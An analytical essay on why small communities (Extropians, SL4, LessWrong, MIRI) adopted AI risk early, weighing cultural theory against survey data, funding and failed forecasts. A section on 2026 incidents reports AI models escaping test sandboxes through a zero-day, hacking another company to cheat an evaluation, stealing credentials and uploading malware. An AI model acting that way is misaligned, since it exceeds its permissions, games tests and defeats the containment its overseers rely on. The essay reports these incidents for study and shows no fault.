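The ties between the carriers and the AI companies are easier to document than any effect of money on the carriers' beliefs. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Tallinn, who later co-founded the Cambridge center and the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor, and Google bought the company in 2014. Musk, Altman, Thiel and others started OpenAI the following year. Torres told Hendrix that Hassabis and Legg already had a long history in transhumanist circles, that Yudkowsky helped get DeepMind founded and funded, and that Altman has openly credited Yudkowsky with drawing him and many others to AGI.

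Torres says less about Anthropic, only that effective altruism and transhumanism heavily influenced it. The company's early funding is better evidence. Tallinn led its first round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part.

Torres concludes that the profit motive explains at most half of the race to build AGI, and that without these ideologies we "almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now." The first claim is plausible for the early years, when no one could expect a quick return. The second goes too far, because Good was writing about such machines decades before the Extropians had a magazine, and researchers had wanted general intelligence for about as long as the field had existed. The carriers seem to have persuaded a few ambitious people that AGI was possible soon and mattered more than anything else. Those people then had to decide whether to avoid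 building it or try to build it first.

The early adopters of AI risk were influential, but that did not make them insiders. Yudkowsky had a small institute and a blog when DeepMind began. He had helped bring about the companies he would later denounce.

### Whom the warnings blamed

In Douglas's account, a shared danger gives people somebody to blame, so if the early adopters of AI risk were a sect, we would expect them to have blamed large companies early and often in their warnings.

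In the Singularity Institute's early years, they accused almost nobody except whoever might someday build a superhuman AI carelessly, and Yudkowsky included his younger self in that group. He thought the fault would be well-meaning people's failure to see how hard the problem was, rather than greed, and that the remedy was for somebody more careful to solve it first.

When real companies appeared, the carriers mostly worked with them. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought MIRI and the Oxford and Cambridge centers to a conference in Puerto Rico with leading academics and staff from the AI firms DeepMind and Vicarious. The open letter that followed was about research priorities. Ahmed and her colleagues open their paper with an imagined student of a later generation who worries about AI, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in the evenings, a career in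 which nobody has to see the employer as an enemy.

The most striking warning of this kind came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It names no company or government and assigns no fault. Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all signed it. They are the people a sect would accuse, and I know of no similar case in *Risk and Culture*. Whether they signed from conviction or to look responsible, they were not being complacent.

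By then other proponents of AI risk had begun to blame the companies. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute asked "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that this was too little, and that preventing a superhuman AI was worth risking nuclear war. MIRI, which had spent most of its existence on research, changed its strategy, and Yudkowsky's 2025 book took the same hard line.

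Open protest followed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes a "Stop the AI Race" demonstration that featured a speech by Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI's American branch, but calls the protesters' demands hedged. It also notes that the "doomer" writings that moved Altman to found OpenAI later helped motivate a violent attack, which PauseAI condemned.

This order of events fits poorly with the sect reading, because the accusations came when the carriers were richer and better known than ever. In 2002, when they were few and poor and most needed an enemy, they hardly had one. Defenders of the sect reading could borrow Sivan's finding from Israel that a closed group with generous friends has less need to condemn the world around it. That would explain the polite years after Thiel arrived, but not the years before him, when Yudkowsky was mostly blaming careless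 programmers. The simplest explanation is that the companies they later accused did not exist in the early years, and several did by 2023.

The insider reading does a little better. It explains why so many worried people preferred to join the companies or advise them. It should also predict that donors' interests limit what their beneficiaries say, but the evidence for that is mixed. MIRI became more hostile to the companies while taking most of its new money from people whose wealth came from outside AI. Buterin's fortune comes from Ethereum, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists two anonymous Ethereum investors, one in 2017 and one in 2026. Perhaps such donors left MIRI free to speak. The harder line didn't ruin MIRI financially. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports about $3.4 million with matching funds, the strongest fundraiser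 in its history, although it had hoped for $6 million.

Torres is unimpressed by the change of heart, and says in the interview with Hendrix that even the most extreme doomers want AGI as soon as possible and only think humanity isn't ready. Yudkowsky's hopes for longer lives and greater minds give that claim some support. Still, someone who would bomb a data center to stop a company is not serving that company's interests, whatever his long-term hopes. Tallinn is harder for everybody to explain, because he invested in DeepMind and Anthropic but has also given $1.6 million to MIRI, which wants governments to stop both companies from building superintelligence.

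## The case that small groups noticed a real danger first

Tallinn would presumably explain his worry more simply, by saying that he found the argument convincing, and so would most of the early adopters. The argument was that a machine that outthinks people and has the wrong goal would be hard to stop, that nobody knew how to give a machine the right goal, and that few researchers were trying to find out. On this reading, the early adopters saw a real danger first because, unlike most professionals, they were free to follow the argument.

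Hacking's 1982 review of *Risk and Culture* in The New York Review of Books allows for this reading. Douglas and Wildavsky end the book by recommending resilient central institutions as protection against dangers that nobody has recognized yet. They borrow the idea from ecology, where an organism armed against a fixed list of threats copes badly with a new one. Hacking objected that this conclusion did not follow from their analysis. He argued that new technologies were arriving faster and interacting in ways nobody foresaw, so Douglas and Wildavsky could equally well have concluded that society needs "endlessly proliferating border sects" to make people notice new dangers in time.

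The history of risk analysis gives him some support. Hacking writes that popular agitation about environmental hazards began on the border around 1965, and that professional risk analysis followed in 1969. Chauncey Starr, who wrote the profession's founding paper, was vice chairman of a research institute funded by the electric utilities, an industry the protesters had complained about. Concern about AI followed a similar order, from a mailing list and a tiny institute in 2000 to the researchers' open letter in 2015.

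The small communities that adopted AI risk early also had a reason unrelated to group cohesion for choosing a vast danger. Engineers commonly measure a risk by multiplying its probability by its magnitude, which Tansey and O'Riordan write as R = PM. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion deaths equals eight million expected deaths. Anyone who accepts this method will rank extinction above most ordinary hazards, whether they belong to a sect or work alone.

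### What an odd belief costs

A young AI researcher in 2003 who was convinced that superhuman machines might kill everyone could expect jokes and perhaps a slower career, and would have found few colleagues to discuss the problem with. The field had lost funding more than once after promising too much, and talk of superhuman machines sounded like another inflated promise. Saying that success would be fatal was also a poor argument for a grant.

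Subscribers to SL4 had no grant or department to worry about. They risked only a few rude replies if they argued badly, and they could win the respect of people who prized strange arguments. Many Extropians had already given up any claim to respectability, so they had little to lose by worrying about AI. McClellan opened his 1995 story in a national newspaper with a man called Jay Prime Positive describing the body he wanted after he had uploaded his mind to a computer. The newspaper called the Extropians "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

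Douglas saw the same freedom at the edges of the professions. She thought professional institutions narrow what people investigate and keep them close to the evidence. On the fringes, where those institutions are weak, people also more readily believe explanations that assign blame. "This is why the fringes are innovative," she wrote, and why so little of what they invent enters established practice. If she is right, the same lack of supervision makes a group both inventive and gullible, so it is unlikely to be one without the other.

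Yudkowsky used an experiment to explain why professionals might keep quiet. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when they were coughing. Students who sat with two actors feigning indifference reported it 10 percent of the time. The students didn't want to look panicky, so they hid their alarm, and each took the others' calm as a sign of safety.

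Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm helps mainly by telling people that they can leave the building without embarrassment. Grace (2021) takes him to mean that no development in AI will ever do the same by proving the danger so clearly that everyone knows that everyone else knows it. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 came fairly close to being such an alarm, because once the heads of the leading companies had signed a warning about "extinction", other people could use the word with less embarrassment. But the statement was an attempt to persuade people, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about proof of the danger.

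The explanation works only if a fair number of professionals were privately worried, or would have been if they had looked into the question. Some probably did not believe in the danger. Several founders of AI research in the 1950s and 1960s expected machines to match people within a couple of decades and had generous funding, yet they showed little interest in safety, and not because they were hiding a fear to protect their grants.

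Yet later experts had no firm forecast with which to counter the hobbyists'. In a survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading AI conferences in 2015, one version of the question asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this an even chance of happening within 44 years. Another version asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the answer was 121 years. The 77-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that many respondents were guessing, which makes their lack of alarm weaker evidence against the danger.

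Social pressure can also produce alarm. On a mailing list whose most admired members are frightened, staying calm may be embarrassing. Some SL4 subscribers never accepted that AI was dangerous by default, so the pressure there had limits, but the smoke experiment gives no reason to think that small groups are immune to social pressure.

### Warnings from individuals

Individuals could see the danger without belonging to a community. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, trace concern about it from novelists and playwrights to the computer scientist Alan Turing, who warned of it in 1951. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), wrote that the difficulty was making sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one people actually want. I. J. Good added that a machine might improve itself so quickly that people would lose control.

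In 1992, the year before his essay on the Singularity, Vinge published the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a superhuman AI threatens a civilization spanning the galaxy. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared self-copying robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom), and he proposed that scientists give up some kinds of research.

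None of them belonged to anything like a sect when they wrote. Most had secure positions, which fits the argument about ridicule in a different way, since a famous professor or a wealthy executive can survive some of it. They also disagreed about what to do. Joy wanted to hold back, while the roboticist Hans Moravec had argued in 1988 that AI might end the human species and that people should pursue it eagerly anyway. In a dialogue in one of Kurzweil's books from the late 1990s, an imagined reader asks whether people are risking the survival of the human race for the benefits of AI, and Kurzweil answers, "Yeah, basically."

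Warnings from individuals rarely led to sustained work. In 1970 Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed superhuman machines and the necessary safeguards by 1980. In 1982 he proposed a plan for an ethical machine, but there was still no association to take it up. Keeping the danger under discussion seems to have taken a community. The Singularity Institute opened three months after Joy's essay, and its members, unlike Joy's readers, were still working on the problem ten years later.

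This weakens the claim that small groups noticed the danger first. They were the first to give it sustained attention, and for a time they seem not to have known how much others had done. As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, "there are no existing major works to cite", although Good had been writing on the subject for more than forty years.

From the early 1990s, some academic philosophers also studied how to make computer systems act ethically, a field that came to be called machine ethics. They mostly considered systems of modest ability and had little contact with the people on the lists. Although they asked whether a machine could do wrong, hardly any of them asked whether one could kill everybody. One would expect this if asking the more outlandish question was more likely to hurt their standing, but they may simply have found the nearer problems more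 tractable.

### What else the same people expected

In a forum where people face little penalty for odd beliefs, false beliefs will survive along with true ones. To judge whether the people who worried about AI risk early were perceptive or merely unafraid of sounding strange, it helps to look at what else they and their associates expected.

| Expectation | Who held it, and when | What happened |
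|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology able to destroy humanity, by 2010 | Yudkowsky, 1999 | No such technology exists |
| Superhuman AI from his own small team, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Yudkowsky, 2001 | The team built none |
| A sudden leap by an AI that needs little computing power | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Progress has required enormous computing power |
| Detailed forecasts of medicine in 2008 | Mike Darwin and Steve Harris, in the magazine *Cryonics*, 1988 | Mostly wrong, since medicine advanced more slowly |
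| Indefinite lifespans, and self-copying machines that consume asteroids | Seven people around the Extropians, 1995 | Neither exists |
| Digital money that no government issues | Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, 1990s | Bitcoin began in 2009 |

Bitcoin is a considerable success for the Extropians. Finney, Dai and Szabo were all members, and many people suspect that one of them was its unknown inventor. But the Extropians' failures are more numerous, and they tended to come from expecting powerful technology too soon.

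Cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, is harder to judge. Many Extropians favored it, and More later ran Alcor, a major cryonics organization. Nobody has revived a frozen person, but supporters never promised that anyone would by now. They see cryonics as a bet with poor odds and a large prize, and some of them reason about AI in a similar way.

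Nanotechnology matters most here. In the 1990s Extropians and others feared "gray goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume everything. Yudkowsky, who was about twenty, thought the misuse of nanotechnology was virtually certain and wanted superhuman AI to arrive first. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) writes that, as he understands it, this was a large part of the case for founding the Singularity Institute. If so, the first institute devoted to AI risk was founded in large part in the hope that AI would prevent a different catastrophe.

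The feared technology changed from nanotechnology to AI within a few years, while the expectation of imminent extinction stayed the same. A cultural theorist could argue that this is what one would expect of a group that needs a catastrophe to fear, whatever its source. Members of the group can answer that they changed their minds because they found a better argument, and Yudkowsky did publish his reasons for coming to fear AI. It is less clear when or why he dropped his forecast about nanotechnology.

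Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, was arguing that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. He also criticized the 2008 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI that would rewrite its own code after a small programming team had a few deep insights. When Hanson pressed him, Yudkowsky allowed that world economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred billion billion, in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and on what he called content, roughly what is now called data. His side of the argument fits the later history of AI better.

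Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the examples because they were bad, that a complete survey would look better, and that there was about a 50% chance he would have to correct something. Yudkowsky has long told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and some of his defenders think it unfair to hold forecasts he made at twenty against him. Garfinkel replied that twenty is not all that young, and that the old belief closely resembled the current one, since both held that an emerging technology would almost certainly bring doom within a short time.

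The list is also mostly one man's record. Hanson belonged to the same circles and made the better forecast, so the group included a more accurate view than that of its best-known member. The errors about AI were mainly in timing and method. AI has advanced so fast since Garfinkel wrote that dates that once looked absurd now look only years too early. Garfinkel thought the danger deserved extremely serious attention, possibly more than any other threat to humanity's survival.

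### Agents that left their tests

In 2002 Yudkowsky's volunteers had to imagine an AI that wanted to get out of its box, but in 2026 companies had real cases to report. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, reported in July that OpenAI's models had left a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. According to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), the agent got out through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Yudkowsky, when he played the AI, had instead persuaded someone to let him out.

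Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Axios reported that the models stole login credentials and uploaded malware to real code repositories. A mistake in another company's test setup had left the models connected to the internet. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

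These incidents are good evidence for Wiener's part of the argument. The models pursued the tasks their testers had set, but by means the testers did not want. The incidents are also good evidence that containment can fail against a capable system.

The incidents of 2026 are much weaker evidence for extinction. The testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards to see what the models could do, and experts told Axios that the weaknesses in the test environments were preventable. The models were trying to finish a test, not to take over, and people found out and reported it. The case for extinction also requires that later systems persistently pursue harmful goals, that they can defeat every attempt to stop them, and that people keep building them regardless. The incidents make some of those steps easier to imagine but do not establish them.

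Wiener published the best-supported claim, that a machine may pursue its given purpose in unwanted ways, in 1960. The claim that most distinguished Yudkowsky's side in 2008, a sudden leap by a small project, has held up less well. The small groups deserve credit instead for spending more than twenty years on the possibility of an AI escaping control while hardly anyone else did.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

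A complete sociological explanation of why small communities worried about AI would not settle whether they were right. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Douglas was annoyed that intelligent reviewers of *Risk and Culture*, some of them anthropologists, thought she had denied that the dangers were real. Her argument depended on their being real, as the Hima's cattle sickness was. People could use death in childbirth as a warning against adultery only because women often died that way.

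Douglas's defense fits AI poorly. Childbirth, lightning and cattle disease kill people or animals in every generation, so nobody has to argue that these dangers exist. No AI has caused an extinction, so the existence of the danger is itself in dispute. Douglas left the size of a risk to the experts. She also observed that in public disputes over risk, anyone who stresses uncertainty seems to be avoiding responsibility. In the early 2000s, the honest answer about AI was that the risk was very uncertain, but neither the people who feared it nor those who dismissed it had much interest in that answer.

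A belief's origin can still affect how much weight outsiders should give to the fact that a group holds it. Probability theory shows how much. The odds that a danger is real, after a group sounds the alarm, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

P(group sounds the alarm, if the danger is real) ÷ P(group sounds the alarm, if it is not)

To take invented numbers, suppose an outsider gives the danger a 10 percent chance of being real and thinks the group would notice a real danger nine times in ten. If the group would raise a false alarm only one time in ten, the ratio of the two rates is 9, and its warning raises the chance to 50 percent. If it would raise a false alarm six times in ten, the ratio is 1.5, and the chance rises only to about 14 percent. The sect reading implies that the false-alarm rate was high, and the failed forecast about nanotechnology is some evidence that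 it was.

The same calculation applies to AI researchers. If they would have stayed calm whether or not the danger was real, because alarm was bad for their careers or because they never looked into it, their calm was almost no evidence against the danger. Critics who discount the carriers' fear because of how the carriers lived have to discount the researchers' confidence in a similar way.

None of this affects evidence that outsiders can check for themselves. They can look for flaws in Wiener's argument and study what the agents did in the summer of 2026 without knowing who belonged to which mailing list.

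## How closed and equal the circles were, and what their members feared

The sociological readings depend on who belonged to which mailing list and how much of their lives they spent there. If the communities that first took up AI risk were sects, they should have been closed groups of near equals, and the members closest to the group should have feared AI most. The groups' rules and habits give some evidence about the first point, and surveys LessWrong users have run on themselves since 2009 give evidence about both.

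### Measuring group and grid

In *Measuring Culture* (1985), Gross and Rayner broke Douglas's two dimensions into things an observer can count. They used five measures for group:

- **Frequency:** the share of members' available time that they spend with one another.
- **Proximity:** how few intermediaries separate any two members.
- **Transitivity:** how far ties overlap. If Ann deals with Bob, and Bob deals with Carol, how often does Ann also deal with Carol?
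- **Scope:** how much of a member's life, from work to friendship, takes place inside the group.
- **Impermeability:** how likely members are to turn away an outsider who wants to join.

They used four for grid:

- **Specialization:** how few of the group's roles any one person gets to play.
- **Asymmetry:** how often two people cannot swap roles, as a judge and a defendant cannot.
- **Entitlement:** how far people hold positions through birth, age or seniority instead of earning them.
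- **Accountability:** how far some members can call others to account without having to answer to them in return.

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the observer averages them to place the group on Douglas's diagram. Monks who eat, work and pray with the same forty men score close to 1 on the group measures, while people who share a commuter train score close to 0.

Nobody seems to have published such scores for the communities that worried about AI. The table below covers the measures that are easiest to judge from outside and adds what members would lose by leaving, which matters a great deal in Douglas's account of sects.

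| | Extropians list, 1990s | SL4, from 2000 | LessWrong, about 2011 | Bay Area group houses, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of contact | About 45 messages a day on the whole list; hours per member unknown | Unknown | Median of 15 minutes a day | Daily; hours unknown, but some sessions at Leverage lasted six |
| Overlap of ties | Some subscribers also wrote to SL4; offline ties mostly unknown | Shared members with the Extropians; offline ties unknown | 23% had ever attended a meetup | Home, friends, romance and sometimes work |
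| Difficulty of entry | Paying members only at first; one email by March 1997 | No known barrier, but a restricted topic | Anyone could open an account | A free room and the residents' consent; refusals unknown |
| Rank | Officers of the institute; none known among subscribers | Yudkowsky set the topic | Karma scores; Yudkowsky could ban a subject | Seldom recorded; some groups had a dominant leader |
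| Specialization | A few people ran the institute and magazine | Unknown | A few ran the site and meetups; many only read | Outside jobs in one house, separate research groups at Leverage |
| Cost of leaving | Unsubscribing | Unsubscribing | Closing a browser tab | A new home, and perhaps new friends or a new job |
| Closest type | Individualism, with some group feeling | Unclear, probably weak group | Individualism, for most users | Sect, in some houses |

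The figure for the Extropians comes from the first archive behind *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which holds 130,000 messages that about 2,000 people wrote over roughly eight years, an average of 65 each. Anyone who read them all probably spent more time on the list than a typical LessWrong user later spent on the site, so the Extropians may deserve a higher group score than their libertarian principles suggest.

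The LessWrong column is based on better data. *2011 Survey Results* (2011), by Scott Alexander, who ran the early surveys, covers 1,090 respondents. Fifteen minutes a day on LessWrong is 1.6 percent of the time available to someone awake for sixteen hours. The highest figure reported was five hours, or 31 percent. Rayner's Brixton Maoists are at the high end of the scale.

Only the group houses look like a sect on these measures, and they are the worst documented. Nearly everything in that column comes from Brennan's interviews, which concentrated on groups that went wrong. Only a small part of the community lived in the houses. In the 2023 survey, 82.5 percent of those who answered had never visited the in-person LessWrong community in California, and 5.7 percent had spent years there.

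However, the surveys probably miss some of the most committed people. In 2012 Alexander found that several friends very close to the community had not known a survey was running, because they spent their time at meetups or in a chat channel and rarely opened the site.

### Rank without offices

Nobody on LessWrong held a title that obliged other users to obey, but Yudkowsky's standing was different from everyone else's. In 2011, 23.2 percent of survey respondents had read almost all of his Sequences and another 15.3 percent had read about three quarters. His Harry Potter story had brought in 18 percent of respondents by then and 28.5 percent by 2023. His ban on discussing Roko's basilisk would raise the grid score on Gross and Rayner's measure of accountability, because he could close other users' discussions and they could not close his.

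This does not rule out a sect, since Douglas allowed that some sects follow a charismatic person. But such a leader should be able to set the sect's chief fear, and Yudkowsky did not manage that. In 2011 only 16.5 percent of respondents chose unfriendly AI as the likeliest cause of a global disaster. A critic on the site thought this looked bad for the Singularity Institute, given how many people had read the Sequences. Another user replied that if 83.5 percent had chosen AI, people would have called it groupthink.

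Karma, the running total of votes on a user's posts and comments, is another kind of rank. In 2011 the average was 658 points and the median 40, so a few users held most of the points. Alexander called the numbers "pretty meaningless" because some people with no karma entered zero and others left the question blank. The 2012 figures were also lopsided, with an average of 1,078 and a median of 4.5.

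Anyone on LessWrong can earn karma, nobody inherits it, and users with a lot of it cannot give orders to users with none. Douglas and Wildavsky's individualists accept this kind of inequality, while members of a sect should resent it. LessWrong's users built the inequality into the site, and they seem to have noticed who had more karma. *2022 Survey Results* uses karma to estimate that its organizer was about a fortieth as well known as Alexander, and suggests that this was one reason why only 186 people responded.

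### How easily people left

Alexander estimated that of the 1,195 people who answered the 2012 survey, about 500 had also answered the year before, 400 had been around in 2011 without taking part, and 300 were new. Turnover was much lower among people who wrote posts than among people who only read. Another user counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, but only about 600 respondents had ever commented. The other 800 or so had either left or ignored the survey.

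By 2016 many rationalists had moved from LessWrong to other blogs, Facebook, Twitter and Tumblr, and that year's survey was aimed at this whole "diaspora". *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) counts 837 respondents for Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, and 354 for LessWrong. Under cultural theory, a sect would be expected to call people who left this way deserters, but the rationalists invited them to take the survey.

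Members also largely decided for themselves what to do with their money. In 2012 at least three quarters of those who answered the question had given nothing to the Singularity Institute or the Center for Applied Rationality. The 2016 respondents reported giving $141,792 in the previous year to MIRI and $483,935 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. Cultural theory predicts that a sect would take little interest in malaria, because the danger is local and repairable.

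### What LessWrong users feared

From 2011 to 2016 the surveys asked respondents to pick the disaster "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100". They also asked, in these or similar words, for the probability that humanity "will make it to 2100 without a catastrophe killing >90% of us". The table shows the chance of catastrophe, which is 100% minus the average answer.

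| Year | Respondents | Had attended a meetup | Picked unfriendly AI | Picked engineered pandemic | Average chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Median date of Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | – | – | – | – | 2067 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 17.8% | 32.4% | 2080 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 27% | 13.5% | 23% | 28.9% | – |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 31.8% | 16.2% | 20.6% | 27.9% | 2090 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | – | 17.2% | 22.5% | 23.7% | 2080 |
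| 2022 | 186 | 38.1% | – | – | 40.8% | 2043 |
| 2023 | 558 | 39.9% | – | – | 42.4% | 2040 |

Engineered pandemics came first in every year they were an option. Unfriendly AI came second in 2011, narrowly third in 2012 behind environmental collapse, second in 2014, and third in 2016 behind nuclear war, which had gained almost five points. The share choosing unfriendly AI stayed between 13.5 and 17.2 percent throughout. Programmers and computer scientists were not much different in the 2012 data, where 14.4 percent of them picked unfriendly AI and 23.7 percent picked an engineered pandemic.

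At most about one respondent in six put AI at the top of the list. The rest belonged to LessWrong anyway, which counts against the idea that fear of AI held the community together.

The question understates concern about AI, though, because it covered only the period up to 2100, as users pointed out at the time. The median respondent in 2011 expected the Singularity in 2080, and a quarter expected it in 2150 or later. Someone who thought superhuman AI would probably kill everyone in 2150 should still have picked a pandemic. A person could also fear pandemics most and support the Singularity Institute, because they thought a friendly superintelligence would be the best protection against every other disaster.

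Fear of nanotechnology had helped to launch the institute, but it faded without splitting the members. Its share of the votes fell from 4.2 percent in 2011 to 3.1 percent in 2014 and 1.1 percent in 2016. Members don't seem to have needed another fear to replace it, since the average estimate of the risk of catastrophe was falling over the same years.

One answer from 2016 does sound like a sect's. The organizers asked users which two of four outcomes would worry them most if machines ended almost all employment. Users chose the fear that the rich would keep everything for themselves 1,066 times. They chose the fear that machines would no longer need people and would let them starve, or kill them, 416 times. Distrust of the wealthy was common among these users, as Douglas and Wildavsky would expect on the border, but it was tied to unemployment more than to extinction.

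### An estimate from Oxford

Participants in a four-day conference at Oxford in July 2008 gave AI a more prominent place. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked them to guess the chance that various dangers would kill a million people, a billion people or everyone before 2100. These are some of the median answers.

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
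|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 percent. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and did not state how many people replied.

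For most dangers, the participants' estimates fell sharply as the death toll rose, but they gave AI the same 5 percent for a billion deaths and for extinction. They seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. They rated an engineered pandemic twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but less than half as likely to cause extinction. LessWrong's threshold of 90 percent of humanity falls between those two death tolls, so the wording of the question may explain part of why its users ranked pandemics higher.

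A conference is a weak group by any of Gross and Rayner's measures. Sandberg and Bostrom's participants went home after four days, and they disagreed about AI policy. Some wanted governments to stop funding such technologies, while others wanted crash programs to get them into the right hands. Yet they rated AI as high as the worst danger on the list. Their choice to attend a meeting about global catastrophes explains the high totals, but not why they ranked AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction. A closed community was evidently not necessary for that opinion, although the conference took place at Bostrom's university, where his ideas had an advantage.

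### Did closer members worry more?

The best evidence for the sect reading is in the comments under the 2011 survey results. A LessWrong member combined three answers (karma, how much of the Sequences a person had read, and time in the community) into one score for strength of membership, and compared it with 822 respondents' other answers. People with stronger ties were more likely to pick unfriendly AI, thought a catastrophe more likely, and expected the Singularity sooner. Each difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

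That is the pattern the theory predicts, but the score measures reading as well as belonging. Someone who reads the Sequences alone, finds the argument about AI convincing and never speaks to another user would score as a strong member. The same people also departed from the community's other enthusiasms. They thought cryonics less likely to work than newcomers did, although more of them had signed up for it or were considering it. They gave a higher probability to global warming, which the scientific establishment accepts. They were also more often libertarian and less often socialist, so the more worried users were, if anything, further from the egalitarian politics that cultural theory attributes to sects. The member attributed the political difference to how long people had been around, probably because Overcoming Bias had attracted libertarians.

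Meetup attendance separates belonging from reading better, because people go to meetups to see each other. The 2022 survey's organizer, who also ran meetups, wanted to know what distinguished the people who came, so he calculated how attendance correlated with every other numerical answer. Its correlation with the estimated chance of a global catastrophe was close to zero, at 0.001. With 160 answers, the true figure could be anywhere between about -0.15 and 0.15, so a small effect remains possible. The correlation with the expected date of the Singularity was also negligible, at -0.068.

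The same 2022 questionnaire included the question "In your own view, is LessWrong a cult?" Ten percent answered yes, 27 percent maybe and 63 percent no. Some respondents were surely joking, since nearby questions were about strangers in hooded robes.

Full-time work on AI risk may have a stronger effect than meetups. *Existential risk from AI survey results* presents the answers of 44 people, out of about 117 invited, who worked on long-term risks from AI. A commenter noted that MIRI staff gave much higher estimates of the risk than the others. The respondents had read much the same literature, so the difference might come from the organization they worked in. But MIRI presumably attracted people who were already alarmed, and those who became calmer had less reason to stay. The low response rate further weakens the comparison between employers.

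Rayner argued that a firm boundary protects a group's beliefs from contradiction. If so, people closer to LessWrong should be worse at judging how much they know. A user tested this on the 2014 data, in which 1,141 people answered ten factual questions and estimated their chance of being right. On average they expected 4.79 correct answers and got 4.40. Those with at least 1,000 karma expected 4.98 and got 4.83. People with closer ties judged their knowledge slightly better, though the relation was very weak. In 2012, veterans had done as badly as everyone else on a single question about the birth of the statistician Thomas Bayes.

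### Did concern rise as the community grew tighter?

Between 2011 and 2014, the share of respondents who had been to a meetup rose from 23 to 32 percent, and more of them found partners through the community. Over the same years, the average estimate of the probability of catastrophe fell by more than four points, while the share who picked AI hardly changed.

Expectations of catastrophe then rose from 24 percent in 2016 to 41 percent in the 2022 survey and 42 percent in the 2023 survey. Meetups can't explain much of that rise. The share of respondents who attended regularly was 10.2 percent in 2014, 10.5 percent in 2022 and 14.1 percent in 2023. The organizer of the later surveys concluded that nothing anyone had tried in a decade had made a significant difference to attendance.

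The share of respondents who worked or studied in AI changed more, from 2.8 percent in 2014 to 18 percent in 2022. The median date respondents gave for the Singularity stayed in the 2080s or at 2090 from 2011 to 2016, but in the 2022 survey it was nearly forty years earlier. The organizer collected the 2022 answers early the next year, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. By then the site had filled with writing on AI. In the 2023 survey, respondents rated whether this had been good for the world, and the average answer was 6.7 out of 10. In informal lists, users named AI content among both the best and the worst things about LessWrong.

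The simplest explanation is that people saw the machines improve. It also fits the move toward earlier dates better than Rayner's theory of sects does.

The rise may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The later samples were much smaller than the 2016 one and came mostly from LessWrong itself, where the most worried people may have stayed after others left for Slate Star Codex. The published results of the later surveys also label the catastrophe question "Global Catastrophic Risk", although it asked for the chance of avoiding one. Anyone who followed the label would have answered backwards, and enough such mistakes would exaggerate the rise.

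### Studies that could separate the readings

The easiest useful study would reuse existing data. Alexander released the 2011 answers as a spreadsheet, after removing 160 people who wanted privacy. It covers about 930 people and has separate columns for meetups and for the Sequences. If people who had read little of the Sequences but attended meetups feared AI more than people who had read all of them but attended none, that would suggest that belonging to the group contributed to the fear. The opposite result would favor the explanation that the argument itself persuaded people. The data should include roughly 200 meetup-goers, enough to distinguish a difference of ten percentage points from chance.

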